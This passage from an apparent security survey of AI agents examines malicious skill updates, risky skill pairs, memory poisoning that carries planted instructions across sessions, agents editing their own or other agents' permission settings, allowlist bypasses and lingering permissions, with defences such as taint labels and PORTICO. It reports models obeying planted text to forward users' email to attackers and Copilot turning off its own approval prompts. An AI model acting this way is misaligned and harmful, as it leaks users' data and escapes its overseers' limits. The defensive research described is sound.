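An approval applies to the version a reviewer examined. In September 2025 an attacker published postmark-mcp, a package that impersonated the email company Postmark. Postmark reports that the attacker built trust over 15 versions, then added code to the next one that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, so the attacker built that trust in two days. A reviewer who checked any of the earlier versions would not have found the harmful code.

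A permission manifest might not have prevented this either, because an email server has to contact the email service, and a hidden extra recipient can be included in the same request as the real one. AgentBound works better against updates that open new files or contact new addresses, because the updated server keeps its old limits until the user approves wider ones.

ClawHub audits each new release, but a registry cannot audit changes that bypass it. Research cited by Koc and colleagues, covering more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, found that developers could change the software behind a skill after approval. The operator of a remote MCP server can also change its software after approval.

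A new audit also examines the updated skill on its own. If an update gives the expense skill network access for the first time, the change may be reasonable for that skill but still create combinations that nobody has checked. Updating every skill with one command makes this easy to miss. An audit on ClawHub, covering a guide to the registry's commands, advises users to review what that command will change before running it.

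Many skills rarely change. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of the skills developers adopted received no updates afterwards. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of ClawHub's software-engineering skills had no updates after their first release, but one had 72 versions. Even rewording a skill can matter, because every edit changes the agent's instructions, as *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) points out.

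A deployer can keep the approved versions and review each update before accepting it. This delays security fixes, though the delay may do little harm for skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that changes made for security reasons rarely produced an observable reduction in risk.

### How many pairs of skills are risky

Spera's theorem does not show how often separately safe skills combine into an unsafe set in practice. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built SkillReact to measure this on ClawHub. They tried to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. Most of the failed downloads they investigated were caused by faults in their own software, but they could not confirm that the missing skills resembled the ones they obtained.

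SkillReact searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, contacting outside computers, handling credentials and starting other programs. The researchers also defined ten forbidden patterns, each combining two or three capabilities. The data-theft pattern, for example, combines reading files and contacting outside computers.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one pattern on their own. The other 651 matched none and form 211,575 possible pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25% (95% confidence interval 19.98% to 24.61%), the two skills matched a pattern when combined. The data-theft pattern appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs.

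Wang and colleagues treat 22.25% as an upper bound on the share of pairs that are dangerous, because SkillReact counts mentions as well as actions. A web address can count as a sign of network access, and the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill handles credentials.

To find out how many flags were genuine, the researchers sampled 20 hits for each pattern, 200 in all. A hit is one pair together with one pattern it matches. Some pairs match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged every sampled hit, and a person who could see both judgements made the final decision. A hit was valid if the skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

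The person judged 39 of the 200 hits valid. After weighting the patterns by how common they were, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of all hits were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

This estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. The data-theft pattern accounts for 42.7% of all hits, but the sample included only 20 of those hits, and two were valid. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of that pattern's hits that are valid is about 1% to 32%. The person also upheld all 159 judgements on which the two models agreed. The models may have been right, but seeing their answers could have influenced the person, and no second person checked the sample independently.

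An estimated 4.05% of all pairs, or about 8,570, are at risk. This figure multiplies the share of pairs that were flagged (22.25%) by the share of hits that were genuine (18.2%). It assumes that the hits on a pair are either all valid or all invalid, and that flagged pairs are genuine as often as hits are.

The second part of that assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose one pair has three valid hits and another has a single invalid one. Then 75% of the hits are valid, but only 50% of the pairs are risky. If risky pairs tend to produce several valid hits each, their true share could be below 4.05%. It could also be as high as 6.78%, if each of the roughly 14,356 valid hits implied by the sample belonged to a different pair. Using the top of the confidence interval raises this limit to about 10%.

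Even a rate of 4% matters to someone with many skills. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, and on average about 1.8 of those pairs would be risky. But ten skills chosen from the whole collection would almost certainly include some that match a forbidden pattern on their own. So for many users, the combinations that SkillReact counts may be a smaller problem than single skills with broad access.

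Wang and colleagues propose that hosts check the whole installed set whenever the user adds a skill. Their program combines the capabilities of the old and new skills, then warns the user or blocks the installation if a forbidden pattern appears for the first time. This took less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection. The check would catch the office assistant's expense and posting skills if it labelled both correctly. However, it ignores patterns that the installed set already matches, so once the user has accepted one skill that both reads files and contacts outside computers, later skills trigger no new warning about data theft.

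### Whether the model uses what is installed

An agent may have all the capabilities needed for a harmful action and still refuse to take it. Wang and colleagues tested this by directly asking models to download and run a program. They used Claude Code with its permission checks off and included the text of two skills that SkillReact had flagged as making this possible when combined. They recorded the commands the models issued, not whether the program ran.

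Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both the download and the command to run the program in all nine of its runs. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight of nine runs and refused in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. In a larger test with 13 flagged pairs, Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download in all 39 runs. Planted instructions were much less effective than direct requests. In an earlier experiment that described the skills only in outline, planted instructions produced no harmful attempts in 27 runs.

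These results do not show that the skills caused the behaviour. To test whether they did, the researchers gave the same request to six models from other vendors and varied only the skills in the prompt.

| Skills in the prompt | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the flagged pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
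| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the flagged pair than with two unrelated skills. The models seem to have responded mainly to the request. Each model had only three runs per condition, so the lower rates with skills are weak evidence that skills make a model more careful. The extra text may instead have distracted the models from the request.

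One possible explanation for the Claude runs is that the host's built-in tools made the skills unnecessary. The agent had Claude Code's own shell and file-reading tool, and the skills were only text in the prompt. A shell can download and run a program without any skill, so the flagged pair gave the agent no new ability. Wang and colleagues did not run Haiku 4.5 with the shell and no skills, so nobody knows whether it would have complied less often. Built-in tools cannot explain the control experiment, because those six models had no tools and the researchers judged only their written replies.

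### Restricting only the skills

A deployer who restricts skills but not built-in tools may therefore gain little. If the office assistant has a shell, it can still read the expense files after the user uninstalls the expense skill. Uninstalling the skill may reduce the risk, because the assistant no longer reads the skill's text, which a stranger wrote, and may be less likely to open those files, but it doesn't change what the assistant is able to do.

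Removing a skill or plugin lowers that limit only if it supplied something the agent cannot get another way, such as the login for an outside account or a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

User reports also suggest that security depends on the whole installation. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about security in OpenClaw. It describes a host whose tools can connect the model to files, a shell and outside services, and notes that failures in such systems often come from combinations of parts. Users' advice included limiting tool access, isolating the agent and restricting its network, as well as reviewing where components come from.

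Built-in tools also make the installation check less useful. If the check counts only skills, it misses what a skill and the shell can do together. If it also counts the shell, the agent matches most of the forbidden patterns before the user installs anything, so the check has almost nothing new to warn about. The check would be more useful for an agent with narrow built-in tools.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which capabilities an agent can reach, while whether the agent uses them depends on the model. Their evidence supports the second claim well. Given the same request, the nine models ranged from complying every time to refusing every time. The first claim is true only where the skills supply the capabilities, and in the Claude runs the host's tools supplied them instead.

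A deployer also cannot rely on the model's choice to refuse as a limit on harm. When Haiku 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.6, with the same skills and tools, nine refusals became attempts.

### When one skill's output affects the next

SkillReact's control experiment asked for harm outright. SCR-Bench, from Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tests whether the context or output from one step leads an agent to do harm in the next. It uses simulated files, services and approvals, and covers three mechanisms:

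- In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a device, and the agent uses another skill to act on it.
- In trust transfer, one skill gives a favourable security review, and the agent then installs a harmful skill.
- In authorisation confusion, one skill gives advice or an assessment, and the agent treats it as approval for a risky request.

The table shows average rates of harmful outcomes across the models tested, then the lowest and highest rates for single models in the combined condition.

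| Mechanism | Models | Baseline | Combined | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 9 | 1.4%, with only the acting skill | 33.6% | 0.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5%, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Trust transfer | 5 | 1.1%, with no endorsement | 83.9% | 25.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 |
| Authorisation confusion | 10 | 15.7%, with unrelated context | 34.0% | 7.3%, GPT-5.4 | 88.4%, Kimi-K2 |

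The capability-flow average combines models with very different results. Two Claude models showed no increase (Opus 4.5 went from 1.2% to 0.0%, and Opus 4.6 from 1.7% to 1.3%). The baseline is low largely because of how runs were scored. A run counted only if one skill found a target and another acted on that same target, which is nearly impossible with a single skill.

The 33.6% rate is more informative because the requests in those runs used ordinary task language and did not tell the agent to chain the skills. Telling it to chain them raised the rate only to 35.9%. So most of the models that combined the skills harmfully did so without much prompting.

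Trust transfer had the largest effect. Xie and colleagues say at one point that the rate of harmful installation rose above 83.89% on most models, but 83.89% is the average of all five. Four models were at 96.5% or higher, and Opus 4.6 was at 25.2%. In this test the skill being installed is itself harmful, whereas the other tests combine two safe skills. The agents almost always rejected the harmful skill when no endorsement came first. A registry that caught it would prevent the problem, as would a host that did not let the agent install skills.

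The evidence for authorisation confusion is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 71.8% rise in risky approvals, a relative increase from 15.7% to 27.0%, or 11.3 percentage points. In the 27.0% condition, the agent had only read a task description related to the decision, with no advice from an earlier skill. Adding a skill that gave strong advice raised the rate to 34.0%, so the skill accounts for about 7 points at most.

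Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that gave only plain findings, using 52 cases that met a stricter standard. Agents approved risky requests in 18.4% of those runs, compared with 35.1% when they read a related task description without findings from a skill. A skill's output may be fairly harmless if it contains only findings and avoids language that resembles approval.

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar problems with real public skills. The researchers ran unmodified skills in pairs inside a sandbox. Almost all of the skills had passed security scans individually, but some pairs led agents to harmful outcomes even when the request described only an ordinary task. This happened far more often when they chose two skills with complementary functions than when they paired skills at random.

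The result does not contradict SkillReact's control experiment. A model that will do harm when asked can do it without a particular pair of skills, but the pair can matter a great deal when nobody has asked for harm. It is less clear how often ordinary users install such pairs. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs with specific harms in mind, which few users would do. But people usually install a new skill because it does something their other skills cannot, so the pairs they end up with are probably riskier than random ones.

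## Memory that carries content into later sessions

In SCR-Bench, one step misleads the next within the same context. Memory can have the same effect days later. Many limits on agents apply to a single session (one job or conversation that starts with a fresh context), and text stored in an earlier session can bypass them.

### How memory works

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways that text gets into long-term memory:

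- Something in the context tells the agent to remember it. The user might do this, but so might a web page.
- A standing instruction tells the model to save whatever seems useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The host condenses a long conversation when the context fills up or the session ends, and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure, in effect writing its own skill.

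Unless someone dictates a memory note, the model selects what to save from a context that mixes the user's words with text from web pages and tools.

Some hosts store a short list of facts that the user can read. Others cut past conversations into pieces and look up the pieces most similar to each new request. Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, has a language model extract facts from each turn and reconcile them with the facts already stored. Such rewriting can hide where a fact came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with this problem, in which a summary makes outside text look like the user's own history.

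Designs also differ in how stored text gets back into the context. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) at the start of every session. OpenClaw leaves memory out until the model calls a search tool. The position matters because models give more weight to the system prompt than to tool results. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that a sentence planted in an email can be saved to memory and return in the system prompt, which defences that check tool results do not cover.

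### Two sessions that are safe separately

Suppose that on Monday the office assistant can read the web and write notes, but cannot open private files or send messages. On Tuesday it can read private files and send messages, but has no web access. The deployer checks each day against the leak rule, under which a leak requires untrusted content, private data and a way to send, and finds that neither day has all three.

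But Tuesday's session also loads Monday's notes. If an instruction from a web page ended up in those notes, Tuesday's context contains untrusted text, and the assistant can leak the files. Any limit that counts capabilities one session at a time has this gap, including Meta's Rule of Two as worded. Lampson's conditions for confining a program avoided it by forbidding the program to keep any memory between uses.

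Spera's closure calculation can catch the problem if the deployer runs it over all the sessions that share a memory store. It also needs a rule that if any session reads untrusted content and writes notes, every later session that loads those notes counts as reading untrusted content. Tuesday's closure then includes the leak. Notes can also carry private data instead of untrusted content, for example if the assistant summarises a contract on Monday and then browses the web and sends messages on Tuesday. An ordinary file that the agent writes in one session and opens in another has the same effect, so a deployer who checks only the product's memory feature could miss it.

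Das and colleagues tested an attack much like the Monday and Tuesday case. Their simulated email assistant reads a planted email in one session. Much later, the user asks for help with a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and the stored text causes the assistant to forward the user's message to the attacker. The researchers used an automated search to refine the planted emails for each memory design. With no defence and 100 harmless sessions in between, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design.

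### Writing, retrieving and acting

Text can do harm through memory only if the host or agent writes it to memory, retrieves it later and then acts on it. The overall rate is the product of the rates for these stages, if each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage.

Dash and colleagues gave Hermes and OpenClaw tasks containing planted text, then checked whether the text reached memory and whether it influenced the answer to a related request in a new session. Hermes stored the text in 66.67% of cases, and 64.70% of the stored texts influenced the later answer. OpenClaw stored it in 34.25% of cases, and 17.40% of the stored texts influenced the later answer. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives the overall share of planted texts that influenced a later answer, which is about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Hermes was about twice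 as likely as OpenClaw to store the text, but about eight times as likely to be influenced by it later.

The write rate alone can be a poor guide to how many planted instructions have a later effect. OpenClaw stored 67.89% of the planted instructions that depended on a routine "yes" from the user, but only 13.79% of the stored instructions had any later effect, or about 9% of those planted.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents partly to automatic loading. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause because Hermes also has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its memory sooner. Both agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B. The later-influence rate combines retrieving the text with acting on it.

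In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages for models behind commercial assistants. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to process, and tries to use it to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. The table covers false memories meant to change what an agent does, in setups where the model writes its own memories and the later request is on a related topic. The last column is the product of the other three.

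| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a low overall rate almost entirely because it seldom wrote the false memory. Once the memory was in its context, the model acted on it 60% of the time. A deployer would lose most of that protection if their host writes memories in some other way.

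The products are only estimates. Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for these cases, so 79% is too high for GPT-5.4, probably because they tested retrieval and action on a common sample of false memories rather than on the ones each model had stored.

False memories had much less effect on unrelated requests. For GPT-5.4, the retrieval rate fell to 13% and the action rate to 14%, for an overall rate of about 1.8%. A host that loads every memory automatically would raise the retrieval rate to 100%. If the other two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 14%, nearly eight times as high.

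Pulipaka and colleagues also tested attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 attacks wrote the false memory on each site. They had picked attacks that already worked in their experiments, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but does not give a general success rate.

### Why a model that stores an instruction may not act on it

Whether a test finds a zero rate of harmful actions can depend on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted models with simulated tools over four sessions. In the first session, the agent looks up company rules and saves them, and one planted document poses as a rule to copy outgoing email to an outside address. After two harmless sessions, the user asks the agent in the fourth to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

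Eighteen of the 29 models sent email to the attacker in at least one run. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, although they usually stored the address. Leong then supplied the content of the email and asked the agent to send it.

| Model | Address stored, draft test | Sent to attacker, draft test | Sent to attacker, send test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
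| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 sent no email in the draft test, but it had not rejected the planted rule. Someone who looked only at the final outcome would have judged the model safe. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news to put in it. The send test changed both conditions, so it does not show which one mattered.

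The wording of the note seems to matter too. In the send test, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward email. They did so in none of the other 23 runs, where memory held a warning or a request to verify the rule, or didn't mention the address. Leong designed this test after seeing the earlier results, and the rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Most of the 29 models in the draft test had only ten.

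### Original entries and copies

A planted entry can also produce others. If the office assistant follows a bad note and then records what it did, the record repeats the instruction. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked this through 155 task sequences with five memory systems. They planted text once, usually in a tool result in the first session, and let the agent continue with ordinary work.

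In GPT-5.6-Luna's runs on task sequences within a single domain, such as banking or travel, the memory systems differed mainly in how often they retrieved the planted text. A-MEM, which stores linked notes, and Graphiti, which stores a graph of relations, both kept some form of the text in over 98% of runs. A-MEM retrieved it in 89.84% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33.43%. When the text was retrieved, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time with either system, so it affected 21.02% of all later tasks with A-MEM and 7.76% with Graphiti. The retrieval rates already include runs where storage failed, so multiplying them by the storage rate would count those failures twice.

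Yang and colleagues compared memory before and after each write to distinguish original entries from later copies. When A-MEM returned planted text, it returned only original entries 60% of the time, only copies 8% of the time, and both 32% of the time. After they had a model refine the planted text for each memory system, the figures for A-MEM were 37%, 13% and 50%, so copies appeared in 63% of these retrievals. Deleting the original entry would have left the copies in place.

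The agent also acted on the refined text about twice as often once A-MEM had retrieved it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. The refined wording could also explain the increase.

Finding every copy requires a record of where each entry came from. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this by retracting all the malicious documents at the end of each simulated run. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the planted entries the agent had saved remained, depending on the model. None remained when entries had source records that carried over when they were merged. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate memory was also lost.

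Planted text can have less effect when memory already holds a long history. When Yang and colleagues first filled memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the text affected fewer later tasks with all five systems, and none with Letta. With Memora, it affected only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of the sequences included at least one affected task. Das and colleagues found no clear decline over 100 harmless sessions, but those sessions came after the planted email rather than before it, and the search had refined the email to take effect when the user raised a particular subject.

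### Memory shared between agents

Giving web access to one agent and private files to another does not avoid the two-session problem if the first agent can write to the second one's memory.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found such an arrangement in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents. Amazon's starter toolkit automatically created a role, or set of permissions, for each new agent. This role gave access to every memory store in the customer's account, so any agent with it could read or alter another agent's memory if it had the store's identifier. Requiring the identifier was weak protection, because the role's other permissions could help an attacker find it.

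Unit 42 reported this to Amazon in November 2025. Amazon said the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The finding is about the role's permissions, not an attack on a customer. A custom role limited to the agent's own store blocks this route.

Some agents share memory on purpose. *Forget to Improve* (2026) studies small models on separate devices that pass useful memory entries to each other. Scoring entries partly by their origin kept the success rate of planted instructions at zero, with up to fifteen planted entries. When the attacker could forge the origin, the rate rose to 30%. The host therefore needs to assign the origin label, rather than take it from the entry's text or from the agent that supplied the entry.

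### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues measured usefulness as an email assistant's average success across seven kinds of task. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a memory that searches pieces of past conversations in every row except the last, which has no memory.

| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own suggestions |
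| Store nothing after reading untrusted content | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything from a session that read the inbox |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No single kind of task |
| Label entries and block sending | 0% | 71% | Replying after reading the inbox |
| No memory | 5% | 18% | Almost all recall |

Six of the seven kinds of task involve memory, so the last row overstates how much a deployer would lose if its agent rarely needs memory. Oddly, 5% of attacks succeeded without memory, perhaps because the assistant sometimes reopened the planted email, which was still in the inbox.

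Of these defences, only labelling comes with a proof. A session becomes tainted if it reads untrusted content or loads a tainted entry, and it stays tainted until it ends. Everything it stores from then on is tainted, and the host blocks sending from any tainted session. Monday's notes would therefore be tainted, loading them would taint Tuesday's session, and the host would refuse to send. This bounds sending only if the host labels every route by which text can pass between sessions.

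The policy may prevent more tasks from being completed than the table suggests. Three of the seven kinds of task involve reading the inbox and sending a reply, so all three should fail under this policy. The average could then be no higher than 57%, yet Das and colleagues report 71%. The policy would also be much more restrictive if notes were loaded automatically, because one tainted note would block sending in every later session until someone removed the note.

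#### Labels that the model sees and labels that the host enforces

A less drastic policy lets the user approve outside information when the agent is about to rely on it. Motwani tested this with six current models in a simulated back office, where planted documents were meant to redirect payments or data. With no defence, between 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 93% (Llama 4 Maverick) of planted items later caused a wrong action. Showing the model a label on each entry cut this to 0–1% for four models, but left 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama.

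When the host enforced the labels, a planted item could succeed only if the simulated user approved it. When the user approved one in ten bad requests, the attack success rate was 5% for Llama and zero for the other models. When the user approved half of them, Llama's rate rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, but the enforced rules do not depend on how a text is worded. Because the rules rely on user approval, they reduce the risk but do not guarantee a limit on it, as with other approval prompts.

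Enforcement makes the agent involve the user more often, even when nobody is attacking. The share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89% and 100% to 86% for all six models. The figure was the same for every model because each run included 15 legitimate facts from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, and the agent needed one exchange with the user for each, which affected 15 of 105 requests (14%). After the exchange, the host stored the fact as the user's own statement and did not ask again.

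Labels without enforcement inconvenienced users more when the model was careful. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests unprompted because the memory system merged the user's answers with untrusted entries and marked the result untrusted, which led the model to ask again. Of its 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. Storing trusted and untrusted entries separately fixed this.

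#### Screening and ranking entries

Filters that inspect text before storing it often miss entries that look ordinary. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences, and the best overall, PromptArmor, caught 84.44% of planted texts with recognisable signs of an attack but 42.50% of those without. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted false statements that contained no instructions, such as a wrong number of playlists. The filter stopped none of the 360, since a filter cannot recognise a false statement without another source to check it against. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory but cut the accuracy of answers from 85% to 30%.

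Karunanidhi also tried ranking memories partly by origin, to favor trusted entries. The default setting made no detectable difference, because trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, and the false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by echoing the likely questions. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted entries were harmless. But when the right answers came from untrusted sources, the stronger setting pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4%. An assistant that gets most of its useful notes from the web would have the same problem.

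A memory defence can withhold memories without good reason even when average accuracy doesn't measurably fall. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four memory defences on harmless conversations and found no detectable drop in accuracy, with at most 4.5% more text for the models to process. Yet one filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. The study provides little evidence about origin checks, because all of its test text counted as coming from the user.

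#### Switching recall off

A deployer can also leave stored notes in place and remove the tool that reads them. Leong tried this on nine open-weight models that had stored the planted instruction in every run. Eight then sent nothing to the attacker, and the ninth's result did not reproduce. In a separate test of models on Amazon's cloud, however, three still sent email to the attacker, in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. They had reread the planted rule in the company's document store, so deleting the agent's notes would not have stopped them either.

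## Limits that the agent or another agent can change

Settings files, like notes, can let one session affect the next. Many hosts keep these files on the user's computer, and an agent that can edit them can change its own limits. People loosen limits too, often by leaving an old permission in place or approving a request they have not read.

### Settings the agent can edit

Suppose the office assistant's host blocks messages to outside addresses but stores that rule in a folder the assistant can write to. The rule reduces risk because the assistant seldom has a reason to change it, but it doesn't bound the harm, since the worst sequence of tool calls could include changing the rule. In Spera's framework, write access to the settings gives the assistant every capability the settings can turn on, so the deployer should compute the closure as though those capabilities were already on. In Harrison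 and colleagues' access matrix, the assistant would have a command for adding rights to its own row.

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw, since patched, in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Attackers could plant text that made Copilot turn off its own approval prompts. Well-designed agents can no longer edit their own settings, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out that this protection fails if a second agent on the same machine can edit them.

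The more agents there are, the more ways they have to change each other's limits. If four agents share a user account and each is barred only from editing its own settings, each can still edit the settings of the other three, which leaves twelve routes to block. An agent that loosens another's limits may not gain any permissions itself, but it can still do more if it can pass work to that agent.

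Protecting the settings file is not always enough either. For *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026. OpenClaw typically ran with all of the user's privileges, and its main session ran outside the sandbox by default. The agent could therefore reach the program that enforces its limits as well as the file that lists them. The researchers call such an attack theoretical and do not report carrying one out, but they attribute the weakness to letting an agent act as the user rather than to a bug that a patch would remove.

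To check a limit, a deployer can find out where the host stores it, which program enforces it, and whether any agent on the machine can modify the stored limit or the program. If an agent can, the limit depends on that agent's behaviour.

### Rules that override other rules

Settings that no agent can change may still fail to do what the deployer intended. OpenClaw relies heavily on allowlists, which specify what the agent may use or who may contact it. A deployer can set these rules globally, for one agent, for one session or for one tool, and precedence rules determine which setting applies when they conflict. From reading the code, Eykholt and colleagues judge that the policies are hard to understand and easy to get wrong, though they did not count how many users had made such mistakes. An automatic audit can miss these mistakes because a policy can be valid without being what the user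 meant.

If each of the four levels can allow an action, deny it or leave it unmentioned, there are 81 possible combinations for a single action. In 50 of them, at least one level allows the action and another denies it, so the deployer cannot predict the result without knowing the precedence rules.

In a 2025 penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system), the same team found a way around the restrictions on a commercial assistant that fixed reported bugs. Its developers had given it an allowlist and a denylist for shell commands, but the assistant skipped the denylist if a command matched the allowlist, so a forbidden command could get through when attached to a permitted one. Claude Code avoids this particular mistake because its deny rules override its allow rules.

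Besides the problem with the order of the lists, some commands on the allowlist could start other programs, including ones the developers had meant to forbid. The developers had chosen commands that agents often used in benchmark tests. Frequent use is a good sign that a command is useful, but it doesn't show what else the command can do.

### Permissions that outlast their task

A permission that an agent needs for one step of a job can become dangerous if it stays in place afterward. Suppose the user logs the office assistant in to a bank's website to download a statement. If nobody ends the session, the assistant can still use the account that afternoon, when it reads email from strangers. An access key that nobody revokes causes the same problem. Old permissions also defeat a plan to keep the leak rule's three capabilities apart by granting them at different times, because the assistant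 may end up with all three at once.

Standing approvals are common among Claude Code users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were very broad. Some allowed every command, and far more allowed any program written in a particular language, which permits nearly as much.

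Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, proposes permissions that end with the step that needed them. The proposed system, PORTICO, is a program that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. Somebody first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is always forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission. In the paper's main example, the agent has to carry a change from one source file into another:

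1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It requests access to the second file. The contract permits this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that the agent must present whenever it reads or edits that file.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handle before the agent's next call. Any later attempt to use it fails.

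PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as a person's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO ran itself. The model therefore cannot extend a permission by writing that it still needs it, or regain one by asking again.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them.

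| Outcome | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent could reread the file after its permission should have ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden write went through, scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden action went through, live model given a planted instruction | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed. They don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions, because each test deliberately set up an attempt to do so. The last row is the most informative about models, since the model followed the planted instruction every time, but it covers only six cases with one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

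PORTICO's protection comes from checking handles when the agent tries to use them. PORTICO also removes cancelled handles from the list of options the model sees, but a variant that left a broad list visible and rejected old handles at the moment of use also let no forbidden actions through. The evidence is mixed on whether removing cancelled handles from the list discourages attempts. In one group of tests, the agent made 84 forbidden requests with the broad list and 67 with PORTICO. In another, it made 39 with the broad list and 48 with PORTICO.

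The agent completed less work when its permissions were temporary. In 37 coding tasks, each run five times, it finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed allowlist. With only its starting permissions and no way to request more, it finished 21%. In a supplementary test on real software projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts had ended a permission too early, and sometimes the model did not request a new one. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write, and that time could matter more to a deployer than the unfinished runs.

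PORTICO can guarantee that an expired permission stays expired only if every tool call goes through it and it correctly identifies what each call will affect. The guarantee would not cover a shell that bypassed PORTICO. As with Miller and colleagues' forwarder, revoking a permission does not recover what the agent has already read, so the office assistant could still put the bank balance in a message.

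### Personal settings that combine badly

Some settings grant no permissions but affect how the agent uses the ones it has. OpenClaw builds the agent's standing instructions from several personal files. One describes the agent's character and values, another describes the user, another holds long-term memory, and a file called Heartbeat lists jobs to do unprompted at regular intervals. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, searched for ordinary-looking versions of these files that would lead an agent to do harm without an attacker.

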